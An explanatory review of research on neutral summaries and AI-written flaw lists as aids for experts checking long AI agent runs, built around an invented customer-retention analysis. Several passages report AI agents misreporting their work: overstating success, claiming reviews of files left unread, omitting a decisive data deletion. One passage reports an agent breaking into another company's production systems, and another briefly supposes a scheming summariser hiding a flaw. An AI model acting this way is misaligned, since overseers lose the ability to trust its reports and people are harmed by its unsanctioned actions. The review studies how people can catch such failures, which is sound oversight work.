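# Flaw Lists and Neutral Summaries as Aids for Experts Reviewing Long AI Work

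## What neutral summaries and flaw lists tell a reviewer

Neutral summaries and flaw lists are AI-written aids for experts who must judge a long piece of AI work but don't have time to read it all. A neutral summary is a short account of what a document contains, or of what an AI agent did, written without looking for faults. A flaw list names suspected errors, weak steps and unverified claims in the same work. The AI model that writes the list is called the critic, and each item is called a flag. No experiment appears to have directly compared the two aids for experts reviewing long work, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies of each.

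Neutral summaries and flaw lists both come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check in full. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang et al. (2021) trained a model to summarise short stretches of a novel and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge the summary of a whole book without having read the book. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh et al. (2022) trained models to write critiques. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented both the chapter summaries and the critiques as help for people who give feedback on hard tasks.

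### Long work and single steps

An agent run is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its steps, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected runs of up to 200 steps and argue that people cannot locate the mistakes in such runs as fast as agents now produce them. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, assembled 50 failed runs with a median log size of 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and call human review at that scale impractical. They also describe an incident in which an agent driven by OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Investigators had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what the agent had done, and on later passes they found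 evidence they had missed earlier.

Long runs are difficult to review because of their length and because the verdict may depend on a single step. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Each step was reasonable on its own, and the run counted as solved.

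In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's choices can be reasonable and still need a person's judgment, and that the evidence about them is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. One of their examples is dropping incomplete records, which can change the population an analysis describes.

### An invented example

Suppose an online shop sent offer emails once a month to 10,000 customers and once a week to another 10,000. It asks an agent whether weekly emails raise retention, the share of customers who order again within 90 days. The agent works for 400 steps and reports that weekly emails raised retention by 8%. At step 212, while tidying the data, it deleted every customer with an empty account-status field. The shop's database empties that field when a customer closes an account, so the agent had deleted the customers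 who had left. It does not mention this in its report.

The weekly emails drove away 2,000 customers, who closed their accounts, twice as many as the 1,000 in the monthly group. None of these customers had ordered again. Of those who stayed, 4,500 in the monthly group and 4,320 in the weekly group ordered again. The agent excluded the closed accounts and calculated retention as 4,500 / 9,000 = 50% for monthly emails and 4,320 / 8,000 = 54% for weekly ones, a relative increase of 8%. When all 10,000 customers in each group are counted, retention is 45% for monthly emails and 43.2% for weekly ones, a relative decrease of 4%.

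Here is a neutral summary of the run, in 60 words:

> The task was to find out whether weekly emails keep more customers than monthly ones. The agent joined the company's order and account tables and cleaned the result. It then calculated the share of each group that ordered again within 90 days. It reported that weekly emails raised retention by 8%, with a significance test and three charts.

Every sentence is true, but the word "cleaned" covers both step 212 and dozens of harmless steps, so a reader has no reason to pause there.

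A flaw list for the same run might contain the six flags in the left-hand column below. The expert sees only that column and has to work out the right-hand column.

| Flag | What a check finds |
|---|---|
| Step 31: the agent's notes misspell "retention". | True and trivial (nitpick) |
| Step 118: joining the tables may count customers with two accounts twice. | Step 97 had already merged duplicate accounts (false alarm) |
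| Step 212: the agent deletes 3,000 of 20,000 customers because a field is empty. These may be the customers who left. | Correct, and the 8% rise becomes a 4% fall (decisive mistake) |
| Step 290: the script recalculates a total that it had already saved. | True and trivial (nitpick) |
| Step 365: the second chart has no label on its vertical axis. | True and trivial (nitpick) |
| Step 400: the report states that the shop assigned customers to the two groups at random. No step confirms this. | Only the shop can say (unverified claim) |

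### What makes a mistake decisive

A false alarm is a flag that points to no real error. A nitpick is a flag that points to a real error too small to matter. A decisive mistake is an error that would change the expert's verdict on the work if the expert knew about it.

In research on agents, *CORRECT* (2025) uses a similar definition: a decisive error is the earliest step in a failed run that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This definition applies only to runs that somebody has already scored as failures. The retention run has no such score. Its code ran, it delivered a report, and it would pass a check for a completed analysis. A definition based on the expert's verdict covers work that nobody has scored yet, but it makes "decisive" depend on what the expert has to decide. Step 212 is decisive for a manager who is about to send weekly emails to every customer, while an engineer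 who wants to reuse the script on a much larger table might care more about step 290.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the wrong belief first entered a plan or fact sheet. If the agent had written "delete incomplete rows" into its plan at step 14, the error began there and step 212 only carried it out. A reviewer could reach the right verdict from a flag on either step, but someone repairing the agent would want the flag on step 14.

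### Scoring a flaw list

Recall is the share of the real errors in a piece of work that the list flags. Precision is the share of the flags that point to real errors. Suppose the retention run has one more error, which the critic missed: the significance test at step 330 counts orders instead of customers, which makes the result look more certain than it is but would not change the verdict. The run then has five errors, at steps 31, 212, 290, 330 and 365. The list flags four of them, so its recall is 80%. Four of its six flags point to real errors, so its precision is 67%. A scorer who also counts the unconfirmed random assignment as an error gets 83% for both.

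If the list had flagged step 330 instead of step 212, recall and precision would be the same, but the shop would go on to email all its customers every week. Grading the flags by severity helps somewhat. Saunders and colleagues had people mark each critique as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before, so a critical flaw counts as much as about eight minor ones. This still understates the gap here, because no number of spelling mistakes would change the shop's decision.

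McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran into the same problem when they scored critiques of computer code. They imagined one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. To avoid ranking these on a single scale, they had reviewers rate separately whether a critique caught a particular bug specified in advance, whether it missed any clear and severe issue, whether it contained nitpicks or made-up bugs, and how helpful it was overall. The rating for the specified bug matters most for decisive mistakes.

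### Why a named flaw is easier to check

The case for a flaw list is that checking a named flaw is often easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of code, where verifying a bug takes less work than finding one. Their approach relies on the more general assumption that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the original work.

In the retention run, reading all 400 steps at a minute each takes six hours and forty minutes, and the reader still has to realise that an empty field means a departed customer. Checking six flags at five minutes each takes half an hour. To check the flag on step 212, the expert opens the step, looks up the 3,000 deleted customers, sees that their accounts are closed and repeats the calculation with them included.

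Saunders and colleagues support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, however long the proof takes to find. The analogy treats the human as a computer with limited time and the model as a computer without limits. A serious error is itself a short proof that a run contains one, but no single item can prove that a run has none, because that claim covers every step. Let V(a, c) mean that the expert accepts critique c of answer a. Asking whether some answer has no acceptable critique then means asking whether ∃a ∀c ¬V(a, c), a problem at a level above NP. The expert still only has to evaluate V, which means recognising a valid critique when one appears.

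The analogy also shows a weakness of flaw lists. One confirmed flaw can be enough to reject the work. But if the expert checks every flag and finds no real flaw, the list supports accepting the work only as far as the expert trusts the critic to have found the flaws that exist.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on a similar saving of effort in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debater needs to point out a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, so the judge can follow one line of dispute rather than every possible one. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) states the hypothesis behind debate, which is that in many domains, identifying flaws in incorrect statements may be easier than directly verifying correct ones. This hypothesis is about the work of the debater or critic, while the comparison between checking and finding is about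 the reviewer's work. A flaw list depends on both, because the critic has to be able to find the mistake and the expert has to be able to confirm it.

A critic sometimes can't locate a mistake. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a claim breaks down into sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. If the agent had built its 8% from fifty small estimates, a critic might rightly distrust the total but be unable to identify the bad estimate. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that refuting one piece of evidence may settle very little when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces.

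Other flaws have a location but take a lot of work to confirm. McAleese and colleagues expected that reviewers might struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims, and note that real bugs can be spread across many lines of a program. The flag on step 212 is easy to check largely because it gives a step, a number of customers and a reason the flaw matters.

### Leaving the search to the reader, or steering it

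A neutral summary may leave the reader to search for the errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) write that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is overwhelming to read, while a summary of the overall process can hide errors in how the agent carried it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their book summaries often left out important details. In an agent run, the missing detail might be the one that decides the verdict, and there is no particular reason for a summary written without looking for faults to include it. Step 212 was one line of code and produced no error message, so a summary could easily omit it. A summary ten times as long might well say that the agent "removed 3,000 incomplete records", but the expert would still have to ask who those customers were.

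Flaw lists carry the opposite risk. An expert may check the flagged steps and search less elsewhere, which is called anchoring. If the list lacked the flag on step 212, the expert might spend 25 minutes on the remaining five: a spelling mistake, a join that turns out to be fine, a redundant calculation, an unlabelled axis and a phone call to the shop about random assignment. Having found nothing serious, the expert would approve the report, perhaps with more confidence than after reading the 60-word summary. The harm depends on how often critics miss the decisive mistake and how much the expert would have searched without a list.

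Flags can also be wrong. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into making mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. An expert who believed the flag on step 118 could change a join that was right and send the shop a new wrong number.

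## Deciding whether a neutral summary is enough

A reviewer often needs help before checking whether the work is right. Someone who returns to an agent after lunch may have forgotten what they asked for, and someone with thirty finished runs has to choose which to open. Many readers mainly want to know what the agent found. A neutral summary can meet all of these needs. In the retention example, a manager who only wanted to know whether anyone had looked into the question could stop at the 60-word summary. But a summary that orients a reader well may be useless for catching the deletion at step 212.

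### Finding one's way in long material

Even for orientation, the measured benefits are modest. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested AI-written overviews of search results in an academic search engine. Outcomes were slightly better with the overviews, but the differences were not statistically significant. Users said they got oriented quickly, and the paper suggests that an overview may help people decide which sources to open without replacing those sources.

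Doctors face a similar problem when they read a patient's record. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians' average review time per visit fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds after their practices introduced AI summaries. The slowest clinicians sped up most, although unusually high times often fall back towards the average anyway. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who answered questions about patients' records were not significantly faster with a summary, yet 87.5% said it would improve their speed. A reviewer's impression that a summary saved time is therefore weak evidence that it did.

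Omissions are a bigger worry than speed. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* identifies missing information as the main problem with AI summaries of clinical notes, and as harder to detect than invented information. A doctor can check an invented diagnosis against the notes, but has no reason to look for an allergy that the summary leaves out. Experts may lose the most by relying on a summary. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey article, reports a finding by Etkin and colleagues that skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original.

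### Three studies of people checking a web agent

The closest evidence on agent runs comes from three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran at Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action, screenshots and short summaries of groups of actions.

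In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it through this existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

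For the second study, the researchers took finished runs and condensed them by hand into three formats:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. Clicking on an action opened the relevant screenshots.
- The citation format was a short text with the answer, its justification and a brief account of the process. Underlined phrases led to screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions that the agent had made. If the task was to price a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. An estimate of the price of a museum membership might assume that the family would bring no guests.

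Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information.

| Format | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so the best and worst formats differ by only six judgments. Each format was also used for different tasks, so the flowchart's wrong answers may have been harder to spot. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking.

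The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they could follow a similar one themselves. Another believed the answer because the planned steps were logical. But a flowchart of the retention run would show the same steps as a flowchart of a correct analysis (joining the tables, cleaning the data, calculating retention and testing for significance), so nobody could tell the two apart by judging the plan.

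Leaving out the process also had drawbacks. Participants used the process to find errors, for instance when they saw that the agent had never checked one of the criteria. With the specification, some felt lost and turned to the full record more often than with the other formats, which may help explain why reviews with the specification took the longest.

The third study therefore combined the specification with the full record, so readers could click a requirement to see the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

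When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = -0.65). Across all judgments, the new interface saved only 12 seconds on average (g = -0.29). Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37 (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that this gain came from right answers, two of which participants rejected with the old interface. Participants accepted wrong answers in 11 of 24 judgments with each interface, but they were more confident in these mistakes with the new one (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale, g = 0.85).

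With so few participants, all of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the faster error-finding runs from -1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so they gave a green tick to requirements the agent mistakenly reported as met. They suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. An automated version would add its own mistakes.

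The specification is also the least neutral of the three formats. In the final interface, a red cross marked each requirement that the evidence contradicted and a yellow question mark each one that remained unknown, and both marks are close to flags. The specification also lists assumptions, which are decisions that could have gone another way. For the retention run, it might list the assumption that customers with an empty account-status field can be left out, which would give the manager most of what the flag on step 212 contains. The 65% is therefore partly evidence that looking for faults helps, and a purely neutral summary may perform more like the flowchart or the citation format.

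### What a good summary can teach

A 2026 experiment with invented languages gives better support for summaries. The researchers generated 48 small languages, each with common grammar rules, rare exceptions, and 100 translated example phrases. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, worked out the grammar from the examples and wrote a short summary of it. Gemma-3-12B, a much weaker model, then applied the summary to new phrases, with a glossary for the vocabulary.

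In one test, Gemma judged whether translations were correct, and each incorrect translation broke a single grammar rule. Gemma did better with the summary than with all 100 examples, and reached 77% accuracy with the longer summaries. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not use a 150-token summary to translate but could use it to check translations, with 64% accuracy against 51% from the glossary alone. This is encouraging for oversight because a reader who cannot do the work may still be able to check it.

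In the other test, Gemma translated the phrases itself. It got 43% right with the best summary, 40% with the 100 examples and 50% with both, so the summary helped even when Gemma had all the original material. How much a summary helped depended heavily on which model wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could translate 93% of the phrases correctly, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples.

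These results may not carry over to an expert looking for a decisive mistake. The judge was a small model, which may struggle with 100 raw examples in ways that a human expert would not. The summaries also taught general rules, which are useful for every phrase they apply to, whereas a decisive mistake may occur only once in a run.

Gemma also used the summary only to check new translations. It never had to find faults in the 100 examples, a task closer to the shop manager's. When the researchers corrupted some of the examples, Opus 4.8 often declined to state a word order. That is sensible in a grammar lesson, but someone who read only the summary would not learn which examples were wrong.

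The researchers also assumed that the summariser was not scheming, that is, secretly working against the people overseeing it. A dishonest summariser could hide step 212 by writing "cleaned".

### Descriptions of code changes

Software development offers much larger samples. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which another developer usually reviews before merging it into the code. Pull requests often come with descriptions, and AI tools now write many of them.

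Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, compared 18,256 pull requests whose descriptions GitHub's Copilot had partly written with 54,188 others from the same group of projects. After weighting the two groups to make them similar in measured respects such as size and the author's experience, they estimated that the AI-assisted descriptions cut review time by 19.3 hours and multiplied the odds of merging by 1.57. However, developers chose when to use the tool, so the groups may still have differed in ways that the weighting missed. It is also unclear whether faster approval is an improvement, since reviewers may have understood the change sooner or may have read the description instead of the code.

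Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found a similar pattern in 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Pull requests with more structured descriptions tended to get faster responses and decisions. OpenAI's Codex used headings and lists the most, and developers merged 82.6% of its pull requests. The median time to a decision was 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, which leaves hardly any time to examine the code. Codex also tended to make smaller changes, and the researchers caution that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

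The content of a description does not reliably affect the outcome either. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 2,823 commit messages, the short notes that accompany individual changes. Messages that explained both what had changed and why were not consistently associated with higher acceptance or shorter reviews. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed about 80,000 older pull requests and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued statements of purpose and explanations of the code, but the best predictor of merging and reviewer engagement was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. A description may help a reviewer more if it gives them a question to answer, such as whether it is safe to delete these 3,000 customers.

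None of these studies counted the defects that reviewers missed. The nearest measure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests had to open a bug fix soon afterwards more often than usual, but they also opened more pull requests for new features. After adjusting for this, the excess of fixes within seven days was 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison covers AI-written code regardless of how it was described, so it doesn't show whether descriptions help reviewers catch defects.

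Many developers say they want more than a plausible account. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. For AI-written pull requests, 55.2% named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. These are self-reports, and the one-minute median for Codex suggests that actual reviews can be less careful. The same paper describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is also when a reviewer would be most tempted to rely on a summary.

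### When the description is wrong

Besides leaving things out, descriptions can make false claims. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by agents and classified 1.7% as clear mismatches. The figure is rough, because their automatic score found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. Among the full or partial mismatches they sorted by hand, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made and 22.0% left out significant changes.

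Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80.0% of the others. This gap doesn't establish that reviewers notice bad descriptions, because some of the mismatched descriptions were only placeholder text, and a reviewer can reject an unfinished change without comparing the description with the code. The omission of a significant change from a description is harder to notice, and this kind of mismatch most resembles the missing deletion in the retention report.

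Checking an agent's report claim by claim gives a much higher figure. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated the agent's success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database error, but the routine it wrote discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same error.

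Agents also misreport how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 68% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted errors at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An expert who accepts such a claim is likely to skip the files the agent didn't read.

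Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents, and compared their final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an expert can be less suspicious of a reported failure than of a reported success.

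A separate model that summarises the record without relying on the agent's report could avoid repeating some of these false claims. But its summary could be true and still leave out the decisive mistake, as in the retention run.

### When to stop at the summary

A neutral summary is enough when the reader's next decision does not depend on the work being right. Choosing which run to open is one such decision, and giving up on a run that the agent admits has failed is usually another. It can also be enough when someone has already verified the work by other means. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, a mathematician mainly needs an accurate account of what the theorem states. The shop's manager would be in a similar position if an analyst had repeated the calculation from the original database.

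A summary can also be enough when the stakes are low and a mistake would soon become visible. A manager who planned to try weekly emails on a few hundred customers for 90 days could reasonably act on the 60-word summary, because the trial would show whether customers were closing their accounts. In all of these cases the summary still has to be true, so it should preferably come from a model other than the agent and link to the steps it covers.

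The summary is no longer enough once the manager is about to email every customer, and its wording gives some warning signs. Vague words such as "cleaned", "validated" or "handled" should make the manager ask what the agent actually did. A claim of full coverage means little without a list of what the agent opened. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to be wary of a description that seems too short for the amount of code changed, and the same check works for a 400-step run with a 60-word summary. A lack of stated assumptions is another warning sign. Two participants in the final Microsoft study worried that the overview was missing details when it listed few or no assumptions.

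Reviewers can also examine their reasons for approving. If the main reason is that the process sounds sensible, they should ask whether the same summary could describe a run that had gone wrong. For the retention run, a summary of the correct analysis would differ only in its final sentence, which would say "lowered retention by 4%" instead of "raised retention by 8%".

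## Deciding whether to add a flaw list

A manager who has read the 60-word summary of the retention run and still has doubts could ask a critic for a flaw list. Checking the flags takes time and some will be false alarms, so the list is worth adding only if it helps people find serious mistakes they would otherwise miss. The best-known evidence that flaw lists do this comes from two experiments at OpenAI, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024.

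### Hidden flaws in short summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to list as many flaws as they could in an answer of up to a paragraph. The labellers also saw the passage the answer was based on, which came from a story or article, and the request it responded to, such as "Summarize the story's setting". The answers were summaries, but they were the work under review rather than an aid to reviewing it. The passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers chose passages longer than any they had trained the critic on because they wanted the critiques to make a larger difference.

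Each request had three answers. The model that wrote the critiques wrote one, and a labeller wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. One person reviewed each answer unaided and another reviewed it with up to eight of the model's critiques, giving six conditions. Aided labellers could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. No one had a time limit.

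Afterwards, the people who had written the misleading answers judged whether the reviewers had found the hidden flaw and whether their criticisms were valid.

| Misleading answers | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Both detection rates have a standard error of five percentage points. If the two groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain runs from about 4 to 32 points. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Aided labellers still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, even though they had the whole passage.

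The last row of the table shows that the share of criticisms that were valid hardly fell when labellers had the model's help, which suggests that they did not simply adopt whatever it offered. But aided labellers wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

Across all three kinds of answer, the gain was largest for minor flaws and smaller for major and critical ones. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions. For decisive mistakes, the result for hidden flaws is therefore more relevant than the total, although a well-hidden flaw may not be serious enough to change a verdict.

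Aided labellers took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down. They were also harsher. They found fault with 78% of the model's own answers, compared with 54% for unaided labellers, and gave those answers an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. The critiques changed people's opinions, but the experiment had no independent measure of which ratings were more accurate. The researchers had first tried asking people to compare answers, which is closer to giving a verdict, but found that task harder to work with.

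### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues used a more realistic task, in which contractors reviewed Python code that ChatGPT had written for users. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and the median review took about 50 minutes.

To test the critics, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model specially trained as a critic, caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors reviewing the code unaided. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

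The researchers then gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept a comment as it was or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. The code had natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had already noticed, so people were able to find them. These reviews were more comprehensive than those by contractors alone, and about as comprehensive as those by CriticGPT alone. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the contractors' unaided ones.

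In this experiment, people improved the list mainly by removing bad flags. A reviewer who worked the same way on the retention run would remove the false alarm about step 118 but would probably not add the missing flag on step 330. Dividing the work this way is still useful as long as the critic has found the decisive mistake.

### Two rates that are hard to compare

Another result from McAleese and colleagues makes critics look about four times as good as a second reading. They ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor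 rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The 24% alone isn't enough to tell whether critiques help contractors find more serious problems than a second reading would, because it covers only the answers in which the critic raised a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic raises a problem in 250 of them, contractors would confirm a serious problem in 24% of those, or 60 answers, which is as many as a second reading without critiques would find. If the critic raises a problem in 800, contractors would confirm a serious problem in 192, more than three times as many as the second reading.

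Even if the researchers had re-rated only the answers the critic picked out, part of the gap might remain for another reason. Those answers may be worse than the rest, and a careful second reader might find many of their problems without seeing the critique. In that case, the critic would be useful for choosing which answers to reread, but a note to check the answer again would help the reviewer as much as a list of flaws.

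A reader who has just seen a critique may also lower the rating when the problem it describes is minor or not real. Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so there was nothing to check the contractors' judgments against. To isolate the effect of the critique, researchers would have to use only the answers the critic picked out, show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, and have someone else check whether the problems each half reported are real.

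The 24% figure gives a sense of the burden on reviewers. In about three out of four cases, a contractor read a critique of a supposedly flawless answer and did not find that it justified a much lower rating.

### The missing comparison with a summary

Both experiments compared reviewers who had critiques with reviewers who had no aid. This comparison shows whether critiques help, but someone choosing between the two aids needs to know how much more critiques help than a neutral summary. Critiques raised the detection of hidden flaws from 27% to 45%. If a summary of the passage would have raised it to 40%, only 5 of those 18 points would be an advantage of critiques over a summary.

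For some flaws, a neutral summary could work about as well as a flaw list. In Saunders and colleagues' data, one answer described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. A reviewer who had read a neutral summary that said the story takes place in Minecraft would have noticed the error immediately. Since most of the model's critiques were about missing content, a good summary of the passage might have exposed many of the same flaws.

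Readers can spot other flaws only if they have the relevant knowledge. McAleese and colleagues describe a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so files in a folder called "/safedir-old" would also pass. A neutral summary might read "checks that the path starts with /safedir", which is accurate but sounds reassuring. CriticGPT's comment described how someone could exploit the check and suggested a safer method.

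A detailed summary might be enough for an analyst who knew the shop's database to recognise the problem at step 212 of the retention run, but most other readers would need the flag.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) argues for more rigorous baselines in research on human oversight of AI. It concludes from two studies with human judges that people are hard to help meaningfully when they can already see an AI system's output and know that the system is usually right. The same difficulty applies to flaw lists whenever the work under review is usually good.

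Newer designs are stricter in other ways but still don't include a neutral summary. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial in which 50 students will each write a review and lock it. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same time. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second look, which neither OpenAI experiment did. Adding a third group that receives a neutral summary would allow a direct comparison of the two aids.

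### Experts and longer work

The OpenAI experiments also used short material. The longest passages in the 2022 experiment had 3,840 tokens, while the failed agent runs that Raj and colleagues collected had a median length of 286,000. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their code samples were typically short and never spanned several files. Longer work could make a flaw list more valuable, because an unaided reviewer can read only a fraction of the work, or less valuable, because the critic misses more and its flags take longer to confirm.

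The reviewers were paid labellers and contractors rather than leading experts, who might have needed less help. But experts miss a lot too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review article, describes three trials in which researchers planted errors in scientific manuscripts and sent them to peer reviewers:

- In one trial, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight weaknesses, and 16% of them found none.
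- In another, the manuscript had ten major errors. The 203 reviewers caught roughly one in three, and 68% overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results.
- In the largest, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. Short training packages improved this only modestly.

A conclusion that the results don't support is about as serious as a mistake in a paper can be, so expertise alone offers little protection.

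Current AI critics can find many errors of this kind by themselves. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single AI system caught 71. The papers and errors differed from those in the trials with peer reviewers, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would catch nearly all the errors. We don't yet know how many of the 71 an expert would confirm if they were mixed in with false alarms.

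#### Researchers reviewing an AI-written paper

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with experts on long AI work, in *DiscoveryAgent*. They gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review a paper that an AI agent had written about an AI system's work on protein mutations. They had altered the paper to include 36 errors that misrepresented the underlying code or logs, and had removed errors that were very easy to find or nearly impossible to find in an hour.

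Four of the researchers, chosen at random, received the paper and the code and could not use any AI tools. The other four also received detailed records of the AI system's work and an audit agent, a chatbot that could search the code and records to answer questions. On average, researchers with the audit agent found 3.50 of the planted errors, and those without it found 0.25. In the group with the audit agent, 14 of the 33 reported problems matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The unmatched reports are not necessarily false alarms, since the paper may have had errors that were not planted.

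The reported fourteenfold improvement depends on a single discovery, because the four unaided participants found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold. The aided group also had records that the other group lacked, which may account for some of the benefit. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that experts can gain a lot from help reviewing long work.

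Unlike a fixed flaw list, an audit agent can respond to objections. One participant disputed an error the agent had flagged, pointing to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew its claim. But a participant who has to ask questions may never ask about the part of the paper that contains the mistake. Even with help, participants found only about a tenth of the planted errors within the hour.

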